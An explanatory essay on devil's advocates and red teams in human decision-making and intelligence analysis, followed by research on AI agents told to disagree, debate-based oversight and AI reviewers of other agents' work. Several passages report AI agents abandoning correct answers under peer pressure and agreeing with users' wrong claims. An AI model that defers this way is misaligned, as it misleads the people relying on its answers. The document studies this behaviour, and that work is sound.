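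*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues, examined the third step, closer scrutiny, in an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members privately favoured the same option, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. Differences in confidence partly explained this, presumably because people feel less certain when a colleague thinks they are wrong. The advocate may still have helped a little, since an experiment with only 67 groups in four conditions could easily have missed a small benefit.

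The best evidence about decisions comes from a task with a right answer. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. No member alone had enough information to identify the best one. Suppose there were only two candidates. Ben has three strengths, which all the members know about. Anna has six, but each member knows about only two of them, with no overlap. Everyone therefore starts out preferring Ben by three strengths to two, although the group's combined information favours Anna by six to three.

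Groups hardly ever found the right candidate when all their members began by favouring the same wrong one. They did better when members disagreed at the start, even if nobody favoured the right candidate. A dissenter can therefore help without being correct, by keeping the discussion going. Perhaps an appointed advocate who attacked the group's favourite would also get people talking about the right candidate, but the experiment didn't test this because it varied only what members really preferred.

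### Why role-play falls flat

The usual explanation is that listeners discount an objection when they know someone was told to make it, and that the advocate has no belief to defend. The evidence for these two claims differs.

Listeners have good reason to discount the fact that a devil's advocate objects. Suppose 20 of every 100 draft estimates are wrong. A colleague who speaks up only when she has doubts objects to 16 of the 20 wrong ones and 16 of the 80 right ones. When she objects, the chance that the draft is wrong rises from 20 to 50 percent. A devil's advocate objects to all 100, so the chance stays at 20 percent. In the terms of Heuer's matrix, the advocate's objection isn't diagnostic. The evidence the advocate cites may still be diagnostic, since stocks of blood on the border are the same evidence whoever mentions them.

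But this can't fully explain Nemeth's results. Even when everyone knew that the advocate believed her own argument, her objection had less effect than a sincere dissenter's, though it carried the same information. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a role because they can't hope to change that person's mind, and she makes a similar point in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. This is a reasonable guess, but she made it after seeing the results.

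The claim about the advocate's lack of belief has less support. The sincere dissenters and the devil's advocates in Nemeth's experiments followed the same script, so half-hearted arguing can't have caused the difference between them. It might increase the difference in a real meeting, where an advocate who doesn't care may give up after one polite objection. The US managers of 1974 feared instead that advocates would get carried away.

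These explanations are hard to tell apart outside a laboratory, as events before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 show. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* describes an Israeli television report that the head of Ipcha Mistabra four times challenged the view that Hamas wanted quiet in the three weeks before the attack. He wrote to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September and spoke at two intelligence meetings. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, partly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, but the prevailing assessment didn't change.

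Perhaps readers discounted the officer's warnings because disagreeing was his job. But the army also misread or ignored warnings from soldiers who watched the border, and nobody had appointed them to disagree. Bar-Joseph told Milshtein that most of the intelligence directorate, not just its head, was wrong in 2023, and he blamed conformity. Israel had created the unit for this situation. The officer wrote his account in a letter after the attack, and he had predicted a confrontation but not its date or form. To judge the unit fairly, we would also need to know how many of its earlier warnings came to nothing.

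### The case for appointing someone anyway

Nemeth's experiments compare an appointed critic with a sincere one who is certain to speak, because the researchers wrote her lines. A manager can't count on that, because people with doubts often keep quiet, especially when the leader has already given an opinion. The realistic alternative to an appointed critic may therefore be no critic. In the 1986 experiment, where the alternative was consensus-seeking, devil's advocacy did better.

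The role might also help a silent minority speak up. In her interview with Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth says that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that even one mistaken challenger frees other people. An appointed challenger may not break that unanimity, since everyone may assume she secretly agrees with the majority. But a doubter can say "I think she has a point", which takes less courage than raising the objection alone. Researchers could test this by forming groups in which one member privately disagrees, appointing an advocate in half of them, and counting how often the doubter speaks.

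An experiment on losing investments comes fairly close to testing whether a devil's advocate helps people voice doubts they already have. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) first asked people individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. They then formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. Over several decisions, groups became less inclined to persist with a losing course when they had both a real disagreement and an advocate. This fits the idea, although the experiment measured how groups allocated money, not who voiced doubts. Cutting back on a losing investment also isn't always right, because some losing investments recover.

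### Conditions for using the role

A leader should look for real disagreement first, for example by asking everyone to write down a judgment before the discussion starts. If someone does disagree, the leader should let her argue her own view without appointing her devil's advocate, since in Nemeth's experiment the appointment cancelled the benefit of real dissent. Another member can support her by taking that role, as in the groups that Greitemeyer and colleagues studied. If nobody disagrees, appointing a devil's advocate is still worth trying, but the leader should expect less from it.

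The remaining conditions come from agencies' experience, which is weaker evidence. The US managers wanted challenges to come before authors had committed themselves to a draft. People who had seen a devil's advocate used on one US estimate in the 1970s found it very useful, but advised reserving the technique for important questions with real uncertainty. Restraint matters because constant objections soon become routine, and a long list of alternatives can be as unhelpful as a single wrong answer. Oren recounts that when it seemed that Syria might attack again after the 1973 war, the new head of Israeli military intelligence gave the defence minister 18 options.

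Finally, someone with authority has to act on the challenge or explain why not. Before the 1973 war, Israel's director of naval intelligence noticed unusual movements of Egyptian ships and issued a war warning to the fleet. The navy's commander approved it, although the national assessment was still that war was unlikely. Fifty years later, the head of Ipcha Mistabra could reach every senior decision-maker, but nothing in the television report suggests that any of them had to answer him. An agency could require decision-makers to reply in writing and name the evidence that would prove the critic right. That would at least make it harder to dismiss an objection because of who raised it.

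## What changes when an AI agent is told to disagree?

Telling an AI agent to disagree reliably changes what it says, but it rarely changes another agent's answer, and gains in accuracy on questions with right answers have been small. These outcomes are easy to confuse because an agent can concede an objection and still keep its answer, or change it for the worse, as people do when they face a devil's advocate.

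### Fifty opinion questions

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three agents debate 50 questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Some committees used copies of a single model, GPT-5.6 Terra, while others used different OpenAI models or models from different developers. Each agent first answered alone, choosing one of the survey's options and writing a paragraph of reasons. The agents then replied to one another for four or five turns.

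On each turn, the agent received a friendly instruction (look for common ground), a hostile one (try to refute every position, and agree only if convinced) or neither. With its reply, it reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering and where it now stood on the original question. The other agents saw only the reply. Qian took five measurements:

| Measure | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
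| Reported agreement | The agent labels its own reply, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" | Strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies with the friendly instruction, 9.5–19.3% with the hostile one |
| Agreement in the text | Another model rates the reply without seeing the label or the instruction | Same rating as the agent's own label in 82–92% of replies |
| Change after a turn | Compare the agent's option with its previous one | A different option in 4.1–5.2% of comparisons |
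| Strength of the position | Read the probabilities that two open models give to their earlier option and to endorsing their earlier reasons | The option stays nearly certain, but one model endorses its reasons less strongly |
| Change over the debate | Compare the agent's first and last options | The same option in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

Without a tone instruction, the agents reported strong agreement in 65 to 92 percent of replies. Under the hostile instruction, pairs of the same model mostly moved to qualified agreement, and only 12 percent of their replies leaned towards disagreement. In pairs of models from different developers, 44 percent of replies did. Yet these mixed pairs changed their options about as rarely as the others.

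The debate about university education shows how agents can argue without disagreeing on the answer. Both agents in one pair rejected the survey's statement from the start. Under the hostile instruction, one attacked the other's claim that university is a human right. The other conceded the point and rewrote its reasons, but neither changed its answer. If many pairs started in agreement, it is less surprising that so few answers changed. Each debate also mixed tones from turn to turn, so comparing first and last answers can't show whether a wholly hostile debate changes more answers than a wholly friendly one.

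In a cleaner follow-up test, Qian regenerated the next reply at 300 points in the debates between models from different developers, this time with a private instruction to oppose the main conclusion of the message being answered. The other agent then replied once. The instruction raised the share of replies that leaned towards disagreement from 26 to 76 percent. But the agents changed their option in only 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.4 percent in the original debates, a difference of about four cases. A longer argument might have changed more options.

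Some agents did change their answers. One agent was asked whether homosexuality is morally acceptable and chose "not a moral issue", reasoning that an orientation is not an act. Its partner replied that most people would take the question to be about real relationships, so this answer could look like an evasion. The first agent was persuaded and switched to "morally acceptable". Qian suggests that this is rare because agents with the same prompt and similar knowledge seldom have anything new to tell one another.

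The study can't show whether debate made any answer better, because the questions have no correct answers. Keeping an opinion under attack is not a failure if the opinion is sound. Qian also evaluated only the positions of individual agents, not any joint answer.

### Contrary agents on questions with right answers

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions so they could check the answers. They wrote eight instructions, ranging from a "peacemaker" who puts harmony first to a "troublemaker" who reasons independently and is willing to disagree. They paired agents with the possible combinations of these instructions and had each pair debate for five rounds. The table gives the share of correct answers on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

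| Pair | No instruction | Worst combination | Best combination | Better model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Qwen3-32B | 83.6% | 82.0% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.1% | 85.5% |

Out of about 1,200 questions, the best combination of two Qwen agents answered three more correctly than the same agents without instructions. The researchers tried 45 combinations, so a three-question lead could easily be luck. The mixed pair gained about one point but still did worse than Qwen alone.

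Yao and colleagues recommend combining peacemakers and troublemakers, but their results don't fully support this, since the mixed-model pair did best on this test with two troublemakers. The evidence for avoiding very agreeable agents is better. The Qwen pair did worst with two peacemakers, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder test, the gap between the best and worst combinations reached 5.9 points.

Agents often fail to settle on the right answer even without instructions to be agreeable. When one Qwen agent started with the right answer on CommonsenseQA and the other with a wrong one, 82 percent of the debates failed to end with both agents right. (This figure includes debates that ended in continued disagreement.)

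An agent told to disagree also produces bad objections, and its confidence is a poor guide to which ones are bad. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, studied a system for grading essays in which one agent praises the essay and a sceptic criticises it. They measured confidence by the probabilities the model gave to its own words, and compared it with another model's rating of each argument. The best correlations on two sets of essays were 0.38 and 0.32 for the supportive agent, but only 0.21 and 0.20 for the sceptic. The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is small and now old, and the researchers did not examine whether the final grades improved.

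### How deference spreads

An agent told to disagree has to work against a strong tendency to go along with the group. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Wynn and colleagues that agents can abandon correct answers under peer pressure, even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones.

Telling a model that its peers agree can make it much more likely to give in to a wrong answer. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 400 humanities questions, a model gave in 76 percent of the time when a group of named peers backed the wrong answer and 44 percent when a user did. The names made no difference. When the model read the same kind of arguments without names, it gave in 36 percent of the time, and 81 percent when a closing line claimed that the peers agreed. A program that passes messages between agents should probably leave out remarks about how many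 of them agree.

An agent that switches to the group's answer may not have adopted the group's reasoning. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models for facts such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. After an agent correctly answered Madrid, three scripted peers all said Rome. Nobody mentioned Spain or Italy. Depending on the model, 8 to 90 percent of agents switched to the peers' answer on questions like this.

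Ni and Zou then decoded the models' internal activity to see which words they were close to producing. In three of the four models, agents that had given in still represented the country their original answer was based on. That country appeared among the top 100 candidate words more often than an unrelated country did, by 85 percentage points in one model and by 22 and 24 in the other two. Ni and Zou call these agents silent dissenters, although they stress that representing a premise is not the same as believing it. Agents that give a unanimous answer may therefore agree less than the answer suggests.

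In the same experiment, a single peer moved at most 10 percent of agents, so a lone devil's advocate may have little effect. The peer was always wrong in this test, though, and a correct one might do better. Agents also need to see their own earlier answers. When Ni and Zou hid these from the smallest Qwen model, it gave in on 89 percent of questions instead of 8 percent.

Agents can also defer to the person asking the question, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether discussion makes this worse. A user asserted a wrong answer, and six open models judged whether the user was right. Over several rounds, each model then saw the others' one-word verdicts and could change its own. Accuracy fell as the discussion went on.

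The researchers then gave each agent a ranking of its peers, based on how readily those peers had sided with mistaken users in an earlier test. This raised the accuracy of the majority's final answer by 10.5 percentage points. Influence shifted from small Llama models to the more reliable Qwen models.

The design probably makes the rankings look more useful than they would be in practice. The user was always wrong, so an agent that contradicted the user every time would have scored 100 percent. Where users are usually right, a warning about agreeable peers could do harm. The agents also exchanged no reasons and never saw their own previous answers, which may have made them easier to sway.

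### A permanent critic or one on call

Some developers have a critic agent object every time. In *RedDebate* (2025), the "devil" agent must reject the other agents' answers whether or not they are correct, and keep opposing them even if the answers improve. The alternative is to bring in a critic only when the agents agree too soon.

The most direct comparison of the two is in Counsel's *What if your devil's advocate is making things worse?*, a company's undated blog post about its own product. Five agents with different roles debated 200 decisions about matters such as company takeovers and crises. One version added a sixth agent that always disagreed. Another added a critic only when disagreement dropped sharply between rounds and most of the agents that had changed position cited no new evidence. This critic left once real disagreement resumed. Three raters, who didn't know which version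 they were reading, scored how robust the recommendations were:

| Version | Debates with premature agreement | Average robustness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No added critic | 41 of 200 | 6.2 |
| Permanent critic | 12 of 200 | 6.8 |
| Critic on call | 38 of 200 | 7.9 |

The post concludes that a permanent critic makes deliberation worse, but its figures show a small improvement. The critic on call produced a larger one, though a recommendation that seems robust can still be wrong. Counsel attributes the difference to fatigue. By the third round, the other agents' replies to the permanent critic had shrunk from 142 words to 52, while their replies to one another stayed about the same length. The agents may have begun to discount the critic, or its objections may have become repetitive.

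*Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (Chang and Chang, 2025) varied the pressure to disagree over time instead of adding a critic. Pairs of agents diagnosed diseases from lists of symptoms in 1,500 cases. The paper's system tells the agents to challenge each other aggressively at first and to build on points of agreement once the debate stops making progress. It got 77.8 percent of diagnoses right, compared with 73.9 percent when the agents stayed aggressive throughout and 71.8 percent when they stayed mild. The best single model scored 72.1 or 73.4 percent (the paper's tables differ), so constant aggression gained less than two points.

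This supports changing the pressure during a debate, but it doesn't test adding a critic in response to early agreement, because Chang and Chang's agents start out contentious and then calm down. Counsel adds its critic after the other agents have stopped arguing. *Silence is Not Consensus* (2025) describes teams of medical agents in which the amount of dissent depends on how difficult the case is, and the tone of the dissent depends on how much the agents already agree. Taking difficulty into account is sensible, because agents also agree quickly when a question is easy. In three of Counsel's 38 cases of premature agreement, the critic failed to restart the argument, and the company concluded that those decisions had been clear-cut.

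### Two advocates and a judge

In another arrangement, two agents must defend opposite answers, and a judge picks one. Suppose two agents have read 400 pages of intercepted messages and the judge has read none. One agent has to argue that Country A will invade, and the other that it won't. If the first quotes an order to clear minefields, the second will look for a passage showing that the order was part of a drill. The judge can then check a few quotations instead of reading all 400 pages. The agents don't need to believe their own side, change their minds, or reach agreement, because the method's success depends on how often the judge is right.

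Researchers developed this kind of debate partly to help people supervise AI systems whose work they can't check unaided. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that debating with more persuasive models leads to more truthful answers. The same year, according to Qian, Kenton and colleagues found that debate worked better than asking the judge directly when the debaters could see an article that the judge couldn't. On other tasks the results were mixed, and extra turns brought no significant benefit. Hidden information probably matters because a judge who has read the article gains less from hearing two agents quote it, one of whom is trying to defend a wrong answer.

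*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) considers what happens when debaters can seek agreement. One intervention tells a debater to make the other side feel validated and avoid contradicting it, while another tells it to put correctness ahead of agreement. Fixed sides offer some protection against conceding just to be pleasant, because each debater is told to defend one answer.

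A judge may help even without hidden information. When Yao and colleagues had a Qwen judge choose between the answers of two Qwen agents, accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 83.6 to 86.7 percent. With one Qwen and one Llama agent, it rose from 81.0 to 86.5 percent. These agents chose their own answers, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when agents are assigned sides. Accuracy with the judge was also only about one point higher than with Qwen alone, and the judged debates used much more computing. Telling the judge to be more agreeable or more contrary made little difference.

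### AI devil's advocates in human groups

According to earlier research cited in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), colleagues may come to dislike a person who constantly objects. An AI agent may therefore suit the role better. The paper also reports that Chiang and colleagues gave an AI devil's advocate to groups predicting risks and found that it could improve their decisions under the right conditions.

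Timing could be one of those conditions. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an AI facilitator for groups of three that becomes more likely to object when everyone quickly approves a proposal without exploring alternatives. It holds back if the discussion has only just started, if people already disagree, or if it has objected within the last five messages. Human leaders get similar advice, which is to look for real disagreement before appointing a devil's advocate.

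An AI agent can also pass on objections that people are afraid to make. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) uses two kinds of agent in groups where some members have more power than others. One acts as a devil's advocate, gently questioning the prevailing view. The other receives confidential comments from junior employees, for instance about whom to promote, and presents them to the group as its own.

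With the second kind of agent, the objection is real but the group doesn't know that a colleague holds it. This protects the junior employee and still gets the information across, but the objection may lose some of the force that sincere dissent had in Nemeth's experiments. An experiment could compare the disguised comment with the same words labelled as an anonymous colleague's view.

### Can another model supply authentic dissent?

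In a team of only AI agents, the nearest thing to authentic dissent is an agent that reached a different answer before it saw the others' answers. A different model is more likely to do this than another copy of the same model, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. The invented figures below extend the earlier calculation about sincere and appointed critics to a model that gets 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong.

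| Critic | Objects to the 20 wrong answers | Objects to the 80 right answers | Chance the answer is wrong, given an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with orders always to object | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Copy of the same model, answering alone | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Different model, answering alone | 15 | 10 | 60% |

An objection from the copy is worth taking seriously, but the copy finds only 2 of the 20 errors. The different model finds 15 but also raises 10 false alarms.

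Real copies may disagree more often than this. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five copies of GPT-4o with identical prompts disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 multiple-choice questions. But on those questions, about 37 percent of the agents' answers changed when the agents reconsidered them without any influence from peers. An agent that changes its answer after hearing a dissenter might therefore have changed it anyway.

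The evidence on mixing models is inconclusive. In Qian's committees, mixing models produced more disagreement but hardly any more changes of position. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, a Qwen and a Llama agent did worse on CommonsenseQA than two Qwens, presumably because Llama was the weaker model. But replacing one of three Qwens with a Llama raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 72.1 to 73.0 percent. Neither study compared a model that really held a dissenting answer to one that was told to defend the same answer.

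Researchers could test directly whether a model finds better arguments for an answer it chose itself than for one it was told to defend. They would take questions with known answers on which two models disagree when answering alone, then show the first model an argument for the second model's answer. In some trials the second model would write the argument, and in others a copy of the first model would write it after being told to defend that answer.

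The researchers could also keep the argument the same and change only its label, saying either that the writer reached the answer independently or that it was playing a role. This would repeat Nemeth's comparison under tighter control, because an agent that receives only text can't judge sincerity from a voice or a face. If the labels were true, the first model would have good reason to give more weight to the independent answer. Some agents should answer again without seeing an argument, to show how many answers would have changed anyway. The researchers would need to count corrected answers and new errors separately, since a persuasive dissenter can cause both.

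Different information may matter more than different models. In the hiring experiment with human groups, each member knew facts about the candidates that the others lacked, so disagreement could bring out new information. Qian recommends giving agents different information or tools for a similar reason, but did not test the idea. Researchers could test it in the same experiment by giving the second model a relevant document that the first has not read.

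## What do red teams add, and can AI reviewers fill the role?

A red team has its own members, time and access to the evidence, whereas a devil's advocate works inside the group that wrote the draft. A red team can therefore find things that group never looked at, and may write a full rival analysis. Nobody knows how much this improves judgment in general, because the evidence comes from a handful of famous cases. AI reviewers are easier to test. They catch many real errors in other agents' work, but review by the same model in a fresh session has shown little advantage over ordinary self-review. Reviewers who only read a finished analysis also tend to miss other answers that the same evidence supports.

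### How a red team works

In the border example, the devil's advocate asked why an exercise would need stocks of blood. A red team could also read the imagery reports that the cell's draft left out, ask a medical officer how much blood an exercise of this size normally uses, and write its own paper arguing for an invasion. This work may take six people a week, while the devil's advocate needs an afternoon.

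The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) concentrates on quick techniques for everyday use, because many organisations can't spare the staff for a formal red team. It also sets out a procedure for those that can:

1. A sponsor sets the question and the limits of the work, and gives the team the authority to do it. The sponsor has to be prepared to act on the findings.
2. The team forms for one particular project. It mixes experts on the subject with good analytical thinkers who don't know it. Six members is ideal, since smaller teams lack variety and people contribute less in larger ones.
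3. The leader makes sure that the team can see the information it needs, and picks techniques to suit the task.
4. The team checks the evidence. It lists every source, looks for quotations out of context, and asks whether the authors relied on too few sources. It also lists the draft's assumptions, including those behind words such as "typically", and rates each one as supported, caveated or unsupported.
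5. The team tests the logic by working backwards from the conclusion. "It's only an exercise" might turn out to depend on an assumption that Country A would call up its reservists before invading.
6. The team considers other possible decisions and looks for ways the plan could fail.
7. The team reports to the sponsor and usually to the original authors. Its criticism should be fair and impersonal, but it shouldn't leave out hard truths.

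The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes red teams from red cells, which take the adversary's viewpoint. US forces often call both red teams.

### Team B and Soviet forces

In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders, suspected that US estimates understated Soviet strength. It proposed giving outside experts the same secret evidence as government analysts and asking them for a rival estimate. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Three separate panels studied Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the panel on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

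Its report acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately chosen members who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. One member was Daniel Graham, the general who had wanted to attach artificial dissents to unanimous estimates.

Team B reasonably objected to the agencies' method of inferring Soviet intentions from counts of weapons and assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. But several of the team's own judgments were poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the real number was about 235. It also found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. Heuer would have agreed that analysts should keep such a hypothesis open, but a lack of evidence doesn't support that hypothesis.

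Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and intelligence analyst, concluded in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* (2003) that Team B had wrongly "corrected" the official estimates on several important points, always towards a greater threat. The official estimates also exaggerated the threat, though to a lesser degree. A 1989 CIA review found that those from 1974 to 1986 had consistently overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. Team B therefore pushed in the wrong direction. A fairer exercise would have included another panel whose members suspected that the agencies were exaggerating the threat.

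### The CIA Red Cell

CIA director George Tenet created the Red Cell within days of the September 11, 2001 attacks. He wanted a small group that would tell officials things other analysts didn't. Micah Zenko recounts in *Red Team* (2015) that the unit wrote short, speculative memos, often on subjects it chose itself. In an early one, it imagined how Osama bin Laden might try to damage the US economy.

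WikiLeaks published two later memos in 2010. One explored what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. This was a good use of a "what if" exercise, since few analysts would have had a reason to raise the question. The other discussed how public support for the war in Afghanistan might collapse in France and Germany, and which messages might prevent this. It hardly challenged anyone's analysis, because it took the policy for granted and looked for ways to sell it.

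The memos explored possibilities and mostly gave no probabilities, so nobody can score them as forecasts. The Red Cell had existed for a year when the agencies issued their mistaken estimate on Iraq's weapons. A standing red team is evidently not enough if it doesn't examine the mistaken judgment, or if nobody acts on what it finds.

### Was bin Laden in the compound?

By early 2011 the CIA had followed a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Its analysts believed bin Laden lived there but had no photograph of him and no witness. Several groups reviewed the case. Shortly before President Obama's decision, Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, had a red team examine it again. The team considered whether the compound might belong to someone else, such as another al-Qaeda leader or a criminal.

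Peter Bergen's *Manhunt* (2012) and Mark Bowden's *The Finish* (2012) give the main estimates. The last column shows the squared error used in the Brier score, given that bin Laden was in the compound when US forces raided it on 2 May 2011.

| Who | Probability that bin Laden was there | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The CIA's lead analyst on the case | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Most of a group of senior intelligence reviewers | About 80% | 0.04 |
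| Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director | 60% | 0.16 |
| Leiter's red team | 40–60% | 0.16–0.36 |
| President Obama's own summary | 50% | 0.25 |

The red team's score was much worse than the lead analyst's, but one event is weak evidence of who was better calibrated. If analysts put ten such cases at 95 percent and only six turned out to be right, the red team's caution would look wise. The team also found no explanation more likely than bin Laden, which may have been more useful to the president than its probability estimate. Leiter pointed out that even a 40 percent chance was far better than any other lead had offered in ten years.

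Morell told Obama that everyone had the same evidence and that their estimates differed because of their experience. Analysts who had recently had several successes against al-Qaeda were confident, while those who remembered Iraq were not. Morell himself thought the circumstantial case that Iraq had weapons had been stronger than the case that bin Laden was in the compound. The extra reviews therefore gave Obama more opinions but little new evidence. He later complained that the probabilities had disguised the uncertainty.

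### What people conclude from the cases

None of these cases has a control group, so nobody can know what the Soviet estimate would have been without Team B, or whether Obama would have ordered the raid without the last review. People also remember red teams from dramatic episodes and forget those that changed nothing. The conditions practitioners usually name are therefore informed advice that has not been tested.

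One thing red teams add is independence from the people whose work they review. Team B had this, but its members were not independent of the conclusion the board expected. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that an unscrupulous user may choose a red team for "hatchet jobs". The opposite danger is capture, in which a team comes to share the outlook of the people it should challenge, perhaps because it depends on them for information or promotion.

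Another condition is access to the same evidence, with enough time to study it. The last is a leader who is willing to listen. Without one, the review becomes a formality that lets an organisation claim to have heard the other side. The US Army seems at risk of this. Lex Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, notes that under Army doctrine, planners should include red teams at specific points. Yet a search of the Army's personnel system in September 2024 found only 235 red-team positions across the active Army, National Guard and Reserve, and the Army had stopped funding its red-team school in 2021. Oren wants trained members down to battalion level, but his evidence is historical examples and interviews, so the benefit is still unproven.

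### Reviewing work in a fresh session

Developers can give an AI reviewer some of this independence by showing it an agent's work but not the conversation that produced it. In *AutoResearch* (2026), for example, a critic receives the hypothesis, plan, results and criteria, but not the reasoning of the agent that did the work.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a fresh session helps. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them in four ways:

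| Review | Planted errors found | Other findings per item |
|---|---|---|
| In the session that produced the work | 28.3% | 4.2 |
| A second review in that session | 22.7% | 4.4 |
| New session, with the original request | 21.8% | 3.2 |
| New session, with only the finished work | 27.1% | 3.1 |

The fresh reviewer, which saw only the finished work, found about as many planted errors as the ordinary self-reviewer and raised fewer other points. On a measure that combines the two, it clearly beat a second review in the original session, but its lead over a single self-review was too small to rule out chance. Some of the other points may be real defects that nobody planted.

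A larger experiment is more encouraging. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, gave seven models tasks from two coding tests, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. In some versions, the agent had to recheck its own work before finishing. In others, a separate critic with a fresh context ran its own checks and sent its findings back for repair. Self-checking changed accuracy by −0.5 to +6.2 percentage points, depending on the test and the instructions. The critic raised accuracy by 3.9 to 9.5 points and added at most 25 percent to the cost, while some forms of self-checking added more than 70 percent.

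In one task, an agent wrote a pattern for finding dates in log files, tested it and declared the job done. A critic then tried a line in which the date came before the network address. The pattern missed the date, and the agent fixed it. A good red team also tries cases the authors didn't think of.

However, the critic was always the same model, Qwen3.7-Plus, so most agents were reviewed by a different model as well as in a fresh context. Hiding the agent's reasoning wasn't clearly better. On Terminal-Bench, critics that saw the full record of the agent's work produced larger gains than those that saw only the changes. On SWE-bench, the results were mixed.

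### A reviewer from another family

In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song gave the same 150 planted errors to models from other companies. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85.

GPT-5.4 may have helped because it is the better reviewer, rather than because different models have different blind spots. On its own it found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 errors to the pair's 82 on the items where both comparisons were possible. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another family, found only 20 percent of the errors, fewer than Claude found by reviewing itself. Builders who want a second opinion should probably consider how good the reviewer is before considering whether it comes from a different model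 family.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, also found large differences between models. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Given the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 percent of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 percent.

Their own system, Skepthical, combines specialist reviewers that use models from all three companies. It found 70.6 percent of the astrophysics errors, compared with 61.3 percent for GPT-5.5 with long, detailed instructions. But GPT-5.5 found 68.9 percent with a shorter version of those instructions, and Skepthical had no significant lead on the machine-learning papers. Skepthical also makes more calls to models, so we can't attribute even its lead in astrophysics entirely to the design of the team.

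### How many objections are false?

How often AI reviewers raise false objections depends heavily on how researchers count. Zubeldia and colleagues also had their reviewers read clean copies of the papers, then used other models and programs to check the clear objections. For most reviewers, fewer than 10 percent of these were definitely false. Objections to the mathematics were false much more often, at 30 percent in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning across the stronger systems.

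Reviewers do far worse when they have to judge whether a whole piece of work is right. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) had ten models judge 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. The models were right 53 percent of the time. The seven lenient models accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong code, and the three strict ones rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct code.

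No model's rejection rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for wrong code than for correct code. Suppose a reviewer at that limit rejects 65 percent of wrong drafts and 50 percent of correct ones. Of 100 drafts, 20 of them wrong, it will reject 13 wrong drafts and 40 correct ones. A rejection therefore raises the chance that a draft is wrong from 20 percent to only about 25 percent, making it barely more informative than an objection from a devil's advocate told to object to everything.

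This seems to conflict with the gains Zhang and colleagues measured. One likely reason is that their critic returned specific findings, which the agent could test and ignore if they were wrong, while a bare verdict gives the agent nothing to test. A reliable verdict would still be valuable. When Cuadron and Gupta used hidden tests to tell agents that their work had failed, without saying why, the share of long projects completed rose from 51 to 59 percent.

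In a separate trial with two models, false alarms did little damage when they were rare. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most two points, because the agents nearly always left the work in a correct state. Rejecting half of the correct submissions cancelled most of the benefit. An intelligence paper is more vulnerable to false alarms because its author can't run a test to check whether an objection is mistaken. AI reviewers also struggle to judge such work. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), three AI reviewers of analytical reports agreed only moderately with human experts.

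### Do models favour their own work?

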